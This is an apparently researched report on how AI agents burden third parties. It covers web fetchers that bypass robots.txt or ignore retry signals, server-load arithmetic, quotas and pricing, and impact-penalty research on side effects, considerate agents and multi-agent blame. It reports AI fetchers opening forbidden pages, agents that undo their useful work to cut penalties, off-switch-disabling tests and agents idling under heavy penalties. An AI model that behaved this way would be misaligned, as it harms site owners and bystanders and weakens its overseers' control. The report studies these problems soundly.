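TollBit, a company that helps publishers monitor and charge AI bots, reported that about 15% of the page-fetching agents it identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 had opened forbidden pages. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* notes that TollBit counts every such visit as a bypass, whatever the bot operator's stated policy. A year earlier, TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt,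 up from 3.3% two quarters before. The 2025 and 2026 results can't be compared directly because the earlier one is a share of requests and the later one is a share of agents. A new agent can also have no recorded bypasses because few sites have named it in their robots.txt files.

The most detailed recent test covers overload as well as access. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up two websites, asked AI services questions about their pages and recorded every request between September and November 2026. When the sites returned a 503 (service unavailable) or 429 (too many requests) error and specified a ten-second wait, no service waited and then retried. OpenAI's fetcher retried too early after the 503 and did not retry after the 429. Anthropic's did not retry after either. The fetcher from xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sent several overlapping requests,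 as it does even when a page loads normally.

A fetcher that gives up ignores the requested waiting time, but it burdens the server less than one that waits and tries again. The services differed more in how many requests they sent. After an internal server error, Anthropic's fetcher sent one request per question, OpenAI's three to eight and xAI's five to seven. When a page redirected endlessly, OpenAI's followed one redirect and Anthropic's nine, while xAI's made 57 to 77 requests.

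Chen and colleagues found that only Anthropic's fetcher visibly requested robots.txt. Their own file allowed every crawler to access every page, so this result doesn't show whether any fetcher would obey a ban. They also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI store the pages they fetch and reuse them to answer other users' questions. Websites therefore receive fewer requests, but users may get information that is a day or more out of date.

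Some agents wait when their own model provider asks them to. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes software that waits for the requested time if it is a minute or less, and otherwise switches to another model or stops. The provider has a contract with the customer and can suspend the customer's account. A small website usually has no such contract or power over an assistant that visits it.

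### A safety margin for a server

The robot formula allows for measurement error and for how far a person can move before the machine stops. A fleet of agents could apply the same reasoning to a server. The following calculation is invented for illustration, and no standard requires it.

Suppose that a site can answer 100 requests per second and that others are using 60. Their use could grow by 2 requests per second every second, for example because a news story has just come out. The fleet needs 10 seconds to notice an overload and stop, so it has to leave room for growth of 20. Its estimate of the load could be wrong by 10. The fleet may therefore send

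100 − 60 − (2 × 10) − 10 = 10 requests per second

In the worst case, other users' real load is 70 when the fleet measures 60, and it grows to 90 by the time the fleet stops. The fleet's own 10 then brings the site exactly to capacity. A fleet that reacts faster can send more, just as a robot that reacts faster can keep a shorter distance. A fleet that could stop within 2 seconds would have to leave room for growth of only 4, so it could send 26 requests per second. If the slower fleet measured 75 instead of 60, its permitted load would be negative, so it should send nothing.

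Suppose twenty fleets read the same load at the same moment. Each correctly calculates that it may send 10 requests per second, so together they send 200. Other visitors send 60, so the site receives 260 requests per second but can answer only 100.

Server load is the sum of what everyone sends, so the amount one fleet can safely send depends on all the others. Robots have this problem to a lesser degree. If every robot around a worker stays far enough away to stop in time, none will hit the worker, however many there are, because each robot's safe distance depends only on that robot and the worker.

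A fleet could allow for the others by treating them as possible growth in traffic. If each of the other nineteen might start sending 10 requests per second, it would have to leave room for another 190. That would put its own allowance far below zero, so it could never visit the site, even when no other fleet wanted to. If the fleets knew there were twenty of them, they could divide the available 10 requests per second equally and send half a request per second each, but someone would have to count them first.

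### Where the comparison breaks down

A laser scanner can see a person approach, but spare capacity is usually invisible from outside. Response times give some indication. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue with random arrivals, the average response time in seconds is

1 / (capacity − load)

In a simple queue that can handle 100 requests per second, the average response time is 25 milliseconds at a load of 60 requests per second, 100 milliseconds at 90, and one second at 99. A fleet of agents that measured 25 milliseconds could infer that there was room for 40 more requests per second without knowing either the capacity or the load. This inference is less reliable for real websites, because distance adds its own delay and a site may answer instantly from stored copies of popular pages while the database behind its rarely read pages is close to failing.

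No single organisation can count all the fleets either. The network company Cloudflare calculated that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026, but Fortune (2026) reported that estimates differ partly because no provider sees the whole web. Sites also struggle to identify their own visitors. The requests Chen and colleagues traced to xAI carried the names of ordinary browsers and came from more than a thousand networks, so limiting each address separately would hardly have slowed them.

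Measurements of server load miss some burdens because they fall on people's attention. Suppose a public office's web form can accept 100 messages per second, but a clerk needs five minutes to read each one. Twelve messages an hour would fill the clerk's day while using about 0.003% of the server's capacity. A fleet of agents that checked only response times would treat thousands more as safe. The false tip in Philadelphia and the pages on the German wiki imposed this kind of burden. Detectives and volunteer moderators have no equivalent of the 429 error that a server can return when it receives too many requests.

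### Quotas, prices, reservations and coordination

The most direct remedy is a quota set by the owner of the shared resource, who is best placed to add up everyone's use. In the example with twenty fleets, the site could limit all automated visitors to a combined 10 requests per second and refuse the rest, even if it knew nothing about the fleets. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes graduated limits instead of outright bans. Agents acting for anonymous individuals would get the same limited free access as human visitors, agents that prove whom they represent would get whatever that person's subscription includes, and training crawlers would need a licence. Each publisher would set its own limits.

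The system works only if visitors identify themselves truthfully. When they don't, sites tend to block anything that looks automated. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) argues that blanket bans and harsh limits also shut out useful services, and it lists accessibility tools among the uses for web agents. Blocking can hurt site owners too. PPC Land cites a Rutgers and Wharton study in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

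Many small sites cannot enforce a quota themselves and rely on a network company to do it. Cloudflare, which serves more than 20% of web domains, planned to block training crawlers and agents by default on pages with advertisements, starting with new domains on 15 September 2026. Such a block is much harder to ignore than robots.txt, but it depends on the type of agent and whether the page has advertisements, regardless of how busy the server is.

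Publishers and the companies that serve them tend to favour charging for content. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes machine-readable terms of access with payment, arguing that robots.txt only expresses a preference and cannot replace a licensing system. A charge for each fetch gives an operator a reason to make fewer requests and reuse stored copies. But Chen and colleagues point out that publishers are then paid only once for a copy that may serve many users. In July 2026 Cloudflare moved from charging per crawl towards paying publishers when an AI company uses their content in an answer. That may reward publishers more fairly, but it weakens the incentive to fetch less.

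Neither kind of payment goes to the visitor waiting for a slow page. To protect that visitor, the price would have to rise when the site is busy. A refundable deposit could similarly protect other patients trying to book at the invented clinic. If the clinic charged 50 pence for each hold and refunded it only when the slot was booked, an agent that held three slots and booked one would lose £1 per appointment, while an agent that held only the slot it booked would lose nothing. However, a wealthy operator could afford to keep holding slots, and some patients could not afford the deposit.

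Reservations would let a fleet book capacity in advance, for example 10 requests per second between two and three in the morning. Engineers who wanted to carry live voice and video over the internet favoured this approach in the 1990s and standardised a protocol for it, RSVP, in 1997. It never spread across the public internet, partly because every router on the route would have had to keep a record of each reservation. Reservations also waste capacity when nobody uses them. The clinic's ten-minute holds were reservations, and they made its calendar look full. Software can also book ahead more easily than a person who suddenly needs a web page.

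Chen and colleagues suggest a lighter form of priority, in which each request carries a label, "essential" or "exploratory". One question can lead an assistant to fetch many pages, only some of which matter for the answer, and the labels would let an overloaded site serve the essential requests first. But if nobody checks the labels, the assistant's operator has a strong incentive to mark every request as essential.

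Operators could also coordinate with one another. Within one fleet, this is an engineering problem, as HiveMind shows. Rival companies may be unwilling to share their plans, and competition law may limit what they can share. Congestion control avoids this problem because senders follow a common rule without needing to communicate. A few companies run the most widely used AI fetchers, so if they all honoured Retry-After by default and added a random delay, the rule would cover a large share of this traffic.

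A voluntary rule rewards those who ignore it. In the earlier example with two senders, suppose B sends 90 packets every round and never slows down. A can send 10 without losses, loses packets when it tries 20, and drops back to 10. B keeps about nine-tenths of the line because A follows the rule. Cloudflare's deterrent is to withdraw trusted status from bots that abuse its signals. This penalty requires proof of who sent each request, and engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, are working on cryptographic signatures for agents.

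These remedies protect the clerk only if the owner measures the clerk's time as well as the server's. The office could accept four messages an hour from agents and reserve eight for people. It would have to count the two groups separately, because under a single limit of twelve, agents could use up the hour's allowance before a real witness opened the form.

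## How can a learning agent be made to weigh its effects on others?

Quotas and prices protect a clerk's time only if somebody thinks to measure it. Developers can also train the agent with a score that drops when it burdens other people. Researchers have studied this mostly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores each step. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward.

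A learning agent gives no weight to effects that its reward leaves out. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes an early warning from *Concrete problems in AI safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) that an agent whose objective covers only one aspect of its surroundings may cause major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain in its task. Designers can't prevent this by listing forbidden effects, because the list would never be complete. For example, a cleaning robot penalised for breaking vases may still vacuum the cat.

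Amodei and colleagues added that side effects matter mainly because they affect others. They wrote, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) takes this passage as its starting point. The first methods for limiting side effects, however, did not consider other people and simply penalized the agent for changing its environment.

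### Charging the agent for lost options

An impact penalty lowers an agent's reward in proportion to the change it causes:

reward for the task − β × deviation from the baseline

The baseline is the state of the world against which designers measure the change, and β sets how heavily a change counts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use eggs and a vase to explain how subtracting the penalty from the reward separates intended from unintended effects. Suppose that making an omelette earns 50 points, taking a shortcut that breaks a vase saves 1 point, and breaking either the eggs or the vase carries a penalty of 5 points. The agent breaks the eggs, because it still gains 45 points, and walks round the vase, because taking the shortcut would mean a net loss of 4 points.

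Deviation is harder to define. Designers could ask whether the agent can still return to the baseline, but then the penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible change. An agent that has broken one vase would have no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, counts the lost possibilities instead:

penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

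The sum runs over all N possible states s of the world. R measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another, so the penalty is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each state. R is 1 for the state the agent is already in and 0 for a state it can never reach. In one version, R shrinks by 1% for each step, so a state ten steps away scores about 0.90. Another version ignores distance and counts only whether a state is reachable. If an agent could have reached all ten states of a tiny world and can now reach only six, that version gives a penalty of 0.4.

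Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in grid worlds. In one, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each move, and a box blocks the way. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. A slightly longer path pushes it to the side. On a scale from 0 for the unsafe path to 1 for the best behaviour, agents without a penalty and agents with the simple penalty for being unable to return both scored 0. Agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1, averaged over 20 runs.

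These scores depended on a good choice of β. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each world and kept the one that did best on a safety score the agent never saw. An operator who already had such a score could have put it directly into the reward. The experiment shows what a well-chosen β can achieve, but not how to choose one without that score.

### The baseline problem

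The state of the world when the agent started works badly as a baseline wherever other people are active. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer while the agent crosses the room. The agent needs the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer has eaten, the starting state can't be restored, so a relative reachability penalty with this baseline led agents to take the sushi off the belt, harming the customer. These agents scored 0, whereas agents with no penalty scored 0.8.

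Designers can instead compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in either case, so the agent has no reason to interfere. However, this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which an agent undoes the useful effects of its work to reduce its penalty. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' worlds, the agent earns 50 points for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the penalty applies for as long as the vase stays intact. Under several versions of the penalty, agents collected the 50 points and then put the vase back on the belt. A booking agent trained like this might make an appointment, collect its reward and then cancel the booking to restore the calendar, leaving the patient without an appointment.

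Turner and colleagues proposed a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it later. This comparison can miss delayed effects, because a vase that the agent has just placed on the belt is still intact. Designers have to simulate the following steps with and without the action to detect that the vase will break.

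However, the stepwise baseline also removes the agent's reason to offset its effects when offsetting is desirable. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops. Unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty. The invented clinic has the same problem. If designers penalized a booking agent for each slot it blocked, it would be penalized for three holds at the start and have no reason to release the two it didn't need. If the penalty applied to changes in both directions, the agent would be penalized again for releasing them.

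Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should be free to undo the steps it took to complete its task, such as opening a door, but should not undo the task's consequences, such as saving a vase. To distinguish the two, the agent would need a causal map of the task. They regard the problem as unsolved for tasks without a clear moment of completion.

All of these comparisons except the one with the starting state assume that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car that does nothing on a winding road will crash at the next bend. Spilling coffee on the seats then adds nothing to the penalty, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's related 2021 proposal to judge an agent's performance against how well it would do if it handed every decision to a human. That avoids the crash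 at the bend, but it requires a human who is free to decide, and too few were available to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Relative reachability requires a comparison between every pair of states, which is a million pairs in a world with only a thousand states. Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a small set of extra goals. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could pursue each extra goal if it took the action and how well if it did nothing. It pays for the difference:

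adjusted reward = R − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

R is the reward for the task, λ is the weight of the penalty, and Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect under extra goal i. Suppose an agent that does nothing could expect 10 under one extra goal and 6 under another. If pushing a crate into a corner reduces the first to 4 and leaves the second at 6, the change is 6 out of 16, or 0.375. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for the push is about 0.25. If the whole task earns 1, the agent does better to take a short detour.

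Designers don't have to know which goals matter. Turner and colleagues generated goals at random. They reasoned that many goals depend on the same things, so an agent that keeps random goals attainable will probably protect the ones people care about. In the crate test, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

Turner and colleagues used 30 random extra goals and tested in five grid worlds whether an agent would trap a crate, bump into a pedestrian, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back in danger, or block a pallet on its way to someone. The full method achieved the best outcome in all five worlds, the 2018 form of relative reachability in three, and an ordinary learner in two. The weight λ had to stay below 1 because reaching the goal ended the episode and made every extra goal unattainable. The agent therefore received 1 − λ for finishing, and it stopped finishing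 once that was negative.

The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that disables its off switch gains ability, which a penalty on losses alone would not capture. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also discourage useful changes.

In the pedestrian test, the penalty did not account for the pedestrian's interests. It discouraged collisions because they removed the person from the grid, which changed how well the agent could pursue its random goals. It would have protected a movable chair for the same reason. This approach works when harming a bystander also changes what the agent can do later, but many harms do not.

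Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the method in a much larger environment. They tested it in SafeLife, a set of tasks from Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). SafeLife is based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns rewards for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. It earns nothing for the green patterns nearby, which it can wreck by walking past. The side-effect score compares the green cells left at the end with those that would have existed without the agent.

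SafeLife has billions of states, so random goals over all of them would have been too hard to learn. Turner and colleagues instead let the agent wander for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress its observations into one number, and used that number as the only extra goal. The table compares the resulting agents with agents trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
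|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells nearby | higher | 28% |
| Create grey cells, many green cells nearby | lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |

Surprisingly, a penalty raised the reward in two tasks. Turner and colleagues suspect that it happened to guide the agent's learning, but they did not establish why the reward rose. They were also surprised that four or eight extra goals worked worse than one. At high values of λ, the agent stopped moving. Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same worlds they were trained in. In a separate test, side effects increased with the number of training worlds.

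All these experiments predate the use of language models as agents, but later work has kept the idea and changed the methods. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but accepts any scoring function in place of the learned Q-values. It also replaces the fixed λ with a weight that the system adjusts while running, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. This would spare designers the difficult choice of λ, but as with robot failures, a large fleet could still cause many violations at a low guaranteed rate. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects the older research to language models that use tools. It cites work from 2021 in which agents learned which actions are reversible from the order in which events normally occur, without comparing every possible pair of states.

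### What a penalty on change leaves out

Lindner and colleagues argue that the size of a change is a poor guide to its value. They imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for every kilogram of waste. One reaction releases a little toxic waste, and another releases more of something harmless, such as oxygen. The agent chooses the toxic reaction because its waste weighs less. Adjusting λ, which scales the penalty, doesn't correct this, since a high value only makes the agent shut the plant. The same penalty would discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no extra cost, because removing it is also a change.

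Designers could weight the kinds of change by how good or bad they are, but they would then have to specify people's values, which the penalty was meant to avoid. Shah and colleagues suggested a partial solution in 2019. As Turner and colleagues explain it, if a room still contains intact vases, people must have been walking round them, so an agent can infer that it should too. This works for objects that people have visibly taken care of, but not for a free appointment, because a slot that someone will need tomorrow looks the same as one that nobody wants.

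The weight λ is difficult to set even when the penalty measures the right thing. Designers often start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful. The range in which an agent is both useful and safe may be very narrow, according to Lindner and colleagues, so one step can skip it. Suppose an agent stays idle at 2.0 and above and behaves unsafely below 1.9. A designer who lowers λ from 3.0 in steps of 0.5 goes from 2.0 to 1.5 and never tries a value that works.

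Better prediction can make this worse. In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually changes the weather, and an agent that could foresee such effects would be penalized for all of them. It would tend to do nothing unless λ was so low that real damage also drew little penalty. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent, instead of two exact futures, so that changes with no predictable direction cancel out. They also propose that the agent ask its designer for advice when the penalty is large.

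### Two rooms and one bystander

A more basic limit is that the penalty measures the agent's own options, not a bystander's. Suppose an assistant must reserve a room for its user. Room A is worth 10 points and room B is worth 9. A colleague, the bystander, will need room A with probability 0.3, and having it would be worth 8 points to them. Either choice leaves the assistant with the same options afterwards.

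A penalty on changes to the assistant's own future options is then zero for both rooms, so the assistant compares 10 with 9 and picks room A. Raising the penalty's weight doesn't change the choice, because the penalty is still zero.

Now suppose that the designers subtract the bystander's expected loss instead, with a weight w. Room A costs the colleague 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points on average, so its score is

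10 − 2.4w

Room B does not harm the colleague, so its score stays at 9. With a weight w of 1, room A scores 7.6 and the assistant picks room B. The choice changes when 10 − 2.4w equals 9, at a weight of about 0.42. An assistant can therefore give the colleague less than half the weight it gives its user and still leave room A free, because the user loses only one point by taking room B.

The result depends on the assistant's estimate as much as on the weight. If it put the probability that the colleague would need room A at 0.1, the expected loss would be 0.8 and room A would score higher, 9.2 to 9, even at equal weight. The methods that include other people differ mainly in where they get such estimates.

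### Imagining a change of places

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had an agent estimate another's interests from its own experience. After each step, the program constructs an imaginary state in which the two have changed places. It then looks up how much the learning agent would expect to earn there and treats this as the value of the situation to the other. Training combines the two values:

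β × own value + (1 − β) × value after changing places

Here β stands for selfishness. At 1 the agent considers only itself, and at 0 only the other.

In the first experiment, a robot shares a small room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns a point for each step it survives, up to 500. When they collide, their positions determine which of them is hurt. An injured cat leaves the room, which removes the only danger to the robot, so a selfish robot gains from hurting it. Less selfish robots learned more slowly and survived for less time during training, but they eventually learned to survive without harming the cat. A robot with a hand-written penalty of 100 points for hurting the cat also did less harm. The empathic method's advantage is that nobody has to anticipate the cat's injury, as long as the robot has been hurt in the same way.

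The second experiment is closer to a shared-resource problem. A robot and a person collect nine batteries. The first battery each of them takes is worth 1.0 to them, their second 0.9, their third 0.8 and so on. If the robot takes all nine, it earns 5.4 and the person earns nothing. If it takes five and leaves four, the robot earns 4.0 and the person 3.4, so the total rises to 7.4. The division was most equal at a selfishness of 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the person.

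Having an agent imagine itself in another party's place only works if both want similar things. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would not be good for a cat. Their program also had access to the cat's location when the robot couldn't see it, and it considered only one other party at a time. The method suits a booking agent even less than the robot, because a booking agent has never been ill or needed an appointment.

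### Rewarding the agent for what others can still do

Alamdari and colleagues in *Be Considerate* drop the assumption that others want what the agent wants. When the agent finishes, it receives an extra reward for the state in which it leaves the world:

α₁ × own reward + α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(final state)

Each V is a possible answer to how well someone else could do from that state, and P(V) is the probability that this answer is the right one. The agent needn't know who will come next. A robot cook in a student kitchen might give some probability to a person who wants milk and some to a person with an allergy. The weights α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients. (The full formula also discounts the extra reward slightly for delay.)

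In the main experiment, two agents must each make a box in a workshop that needs a key, and there is only one key. The agents lose a point for every step. The first agent learns, while the second follows a fixed routine. The table shows their rewards when they work at the same time and the first agent's own reward has a weight of 1.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent | Second agent | Total |
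|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent is indifferent to the second, it leaves with the key and the second never finishes. By returning the key, the first agent loses 1 point and saves the second 90, so it will return the key if it gives the second agent's points a weight just above 1/90. Above a weight of 1, it lets the second agent use the key first, losing 8 points while the second gains 8, which only moves the waiting from one agent to the other. Nearly all the benefit comes from a very small weight, and the same might be true of agents that could release appointment slots with almost no loss to their users.

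Giving one person a large weight can hurt others. In another example, an agent can reach an exit by walking through Alice's garden, which loses her 20 points. With a weight of 1 on Alice, the agent goes round the garden, but with a weight of 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps everyone out, so Bob has to take the longer path too.

Alamdari and colleagues also tried alternatives to the average. A worst-case version considers only the V with the lowest value. In the two-room example, it would treat the colleague as certain to need room A, provided that a colleague who didn't need it would be at least as well off. The loss would then be the full 8 points, and the choice would flip at a weight of 0.125. A no-harm version gives the agent no credit for making anyone better off than they were at the start. When agents had to leave a doll for the next players, the average version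 put it near most of them, the worst-case version put it where the farthest player's walk was as short as possible, and the no-harm version left it where it was because moving it would have hurt one player. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving more weight to whoever would otherwise be worst off. That could help the clinic's patient who can come at only one time, whose loss disappears in an average.

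The hardest part of the method is choosing a realistic set of values and probabilities, which is left to the designer. Alamdari and colleagues did not try to work out where these would come from, and people's gains may not be comparable on one scale. Some reward functions also give the agent a reason never to finish, because the penalty for leaving a mess applies only at the end. They proved that this cannot happen if every step carries a penalty and future rewards are not discounted. A malicious designer could also use the same formula to reward the agent for reducing what others can do.

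A related approach works with an explicit plan instead of a learned policy. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) define harmful side effects by how they affect other agents' ability to act, and compute plans that minimise these side effects.

Designers could measure how much influence bystanders have, as Yang and colleagues do, instead of guessing what bystanders want. In their grid worlds, a bystander's loss of influence depended on the layout, but also strongly on the assistant's objective and capability, which designers can change. But Krakovna and colleagues point out a weakness in such measures. If an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, the number of things someone can bring about may stay the same, even though the customer can no longer eat.

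### False beliefs as side effects

An agent can also burden people by changing what they believe. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective did not specify. If someone secretly eats the cake in the fridge, the rest of the household still expects cake after dinner. Moving an object can leave its owner not knowing where it is. True beliefs can also cause harm. For example, an assistant might correctly tell someone that a shopping centre is open during a pandemic, and that person might wrongly assume it must be safe.

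This describes two of the earlier cases better than physical impact does. The false homicide tip in Philadelphia was dangerous because a detective might have believed it, and the clinic's holds led patients to believe falsely that every appointment was taken.

Klassen and colleagues adapted the considerate reward to people who see only part of what the agent does. In their simulated kitchen, a robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks and leaves. The next person can't see into closed cupboards and expects to find everything in its usual place. A robot with an ordinary reward put everything in the nearer cupboard to save time. Someone who wanted a dish then lost 7 extra points searching, and someone who checked only one cupboard never found it. The considerate robot put everything back where it came from and lost 4 points by doing so.

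Klassen and colleagues also tested a robot that considered the person but assumed they could see everything. It put all the items in the cupboard closest to where the person would need them, which wasted a point when the person looked for the utensils in the old place. In two further tests, only the robot that allowed for the person's limited view avoided harm. It walked round a wet-floor sign that the others knocked over, and closed a cupboard containing expired food that the person would otherwise have eaten.

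The considerate robot weighted the person's reward about four times as heavily as its own. With equal weights, it would not have put the dishes back. It thought the person equally likely to want utensils or dishes, so the person's expected loss was half of 7, or 3.5 points, which is less than the 4 points the robot would lose by putting the dishes back. Klassen and colleagues also wrote the person's possible search routines by hand. Their formula doesn't explicitly model beliefs, so a false belief counts only if it makes the person do worse. A designer who objects to deception as such would need to add another term.

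McIlraith (2023), in a talk with the same title, argued that these effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because nobody can inspect what is in another person's head. Everyone in the room can see a broken vase, but when a patient goes elsewhere because they believe the calendar is full, the agent and the clinic may never learn why.

### When the damage is joint

All these methods train one agent at a time, but harm to bystanders may arise only when many agents act together. In the invented example of the regional booking service, 1,000 agents query a system that can handle 500 at once, and the expected loss is £1,000 a month. A penalty that compares one agent's query with doing nothing is zero, because the other 999 queries would have overloaded the service anyway. This is true for every agent, so the penalties add up to zero despite the expected loss.

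Testing an agent alone also gives a penalty of zero, because a single query is far below the limit. One agent's query matters only if exactly 500 others are already querying, so a penalty calculated for one agent is zero in nearly every situation in which designers might calculate it. Under Kagan's argument about thresholds, each agent would be assigned an expected harm, but only while it doesn't know how many others there are. If each query instead added a small, steady delay, each agent's penalty would be close to zero, but the penalties would add up to the correct total.

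*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) states the difference in a formula that applies to single agents and groups alike. It measures how much better the whole system would do if a given set of agents S switched to their best policy while everyone else carried on:

Δ(S) = J(S at its best, others unchanged) − J(everyone unchanged)

J is the expected performance of the whole system. In the booking example, Δ is zero for any single agent or any group of 499, and £1,000 for a group of 500 that agrees to query at other times.

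In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) split a joint penalty into separate penalties that each robot can learn from. They consider robots that do no damage alone, such as warehouse robots that each carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor. One shelf leaves room for a worker to pass, but several together block the way. Each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then scores the damage from all the plans together, and a second program divides that score among the robots. Each robot then plans again, putting its task first and reducing its share of the penalty second.

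To calculate a robot's share, the program asks how low the joint penalty could have been if that robot alone had carried something else. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formulas are

b = ½ × (worst possible penalty + actual penalty − lowest penalty the robot could have achieved)

share = actual penalty × b / (sum of b over all robots)

Suppose two large shelves are enough to block the corridor, a blocked corridor carries a penalty of 6, and three robots arrive with large shelves. If any one robot had stayed away, the other two would still have blocked the corridor, so a method that compares the penalty with and without each robot would assign 0 to each. Under Rustagi and Saisubramanian's formula, b is ½ × (6 + 6 − 6) = 3 for each robot, so each receives a third of the penalty, or 2. The division in the formula's second line ensures that the shares always add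 up to the full penalty.

The formula also assigns some blame to robots that did nothing wrong. If the third robot carries a small box, either of the others could have cleared the corridor by switching to a small box, so b is 6 for each of them. The third robot couldn't have improved the outcome, but its b is still 3. The shares are 2.4, 2.4 and 1.2. Rustagi and Saisubramanian say that robots already doing their best receive less blame than the others. That is true here, but the third robot's share still gives it a reason to change a harmless plan.

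Another way to divide blame is the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined. For 1,000 identical booking agents it comes to £1 each, because only the 501st to join causes the overload and each agent is equally likely to be the 501st. Rustagi and Saisubramanian consider this calculation too slow for hundreds of robots that differ from one another. They tested their own method in simulation and on small mobile robots, and report that it reduced side effects by changing the plans of only some robots.

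Their design suits a fleet under one operator. The monitor needs access to every robot's plan, and designers or human feedback must already have specified that a blocked corridor is bad. The robots must also accept the penalties it assigns. Because the task comes first, a robot that can finish its work only by blocking the corridor will block it, unless the designers allow some loss in performance. Booking agents from different companies have no common monitor. The clinic could act as one, since it sees every hold, but it could only charge the operators or refuse their requests, not retrain their agents.

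## Do current language-model agents take bystanders into account, and can they be trained to?

The robot cook that put the dishes back needed a hand-written model of the next person in the kitchen. A language model needs less help, because its training text describes many queues, shared kitchens and overworked clerks, and its developer can ask it in plain words to consider other people. Several developers now do this, but it is much less certain that their agents act accordingly, because most safety tests don't measure the burden on bystanders.

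### What developers tell their models

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) told its models to prefer methods that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption "to the user, as well as non-users". A non-user is close to what this report calls a bystander.

The rest of that passage is mostly about protecting the user. Its examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails, deleting the user's files and modifying external documents. Submitting a web form would probably count too. Fetching a page is listed only if the request contains sensitive user data, so an agent would have to infer that its ten-thousandth request to a small website is also a side effect. In the two sample conversations, a careless agent deletes the user's emails or leaks the user's social security number,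 but neither conversation shows an agent burdening a stranger.

OpenAI also required a "scope of autonomy", an agreement between agent and user on which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause. The suggested record has fields for permitted tools, a time limit and a maximum cost. Every scope must include a timer that stops the agent, and any helpers the agent starts must obey the same limits and stop when told to. This would prevent the abandoned helpers that Reid and colleagues describe. But the people who share the clinic's calendar are not party to the agreement, and the record has no field for how many slots an agent may hold, although someone could add this as free text.

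The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec covers other people more broadly. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences, and acting with care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI also expanded its guidance on side effects.

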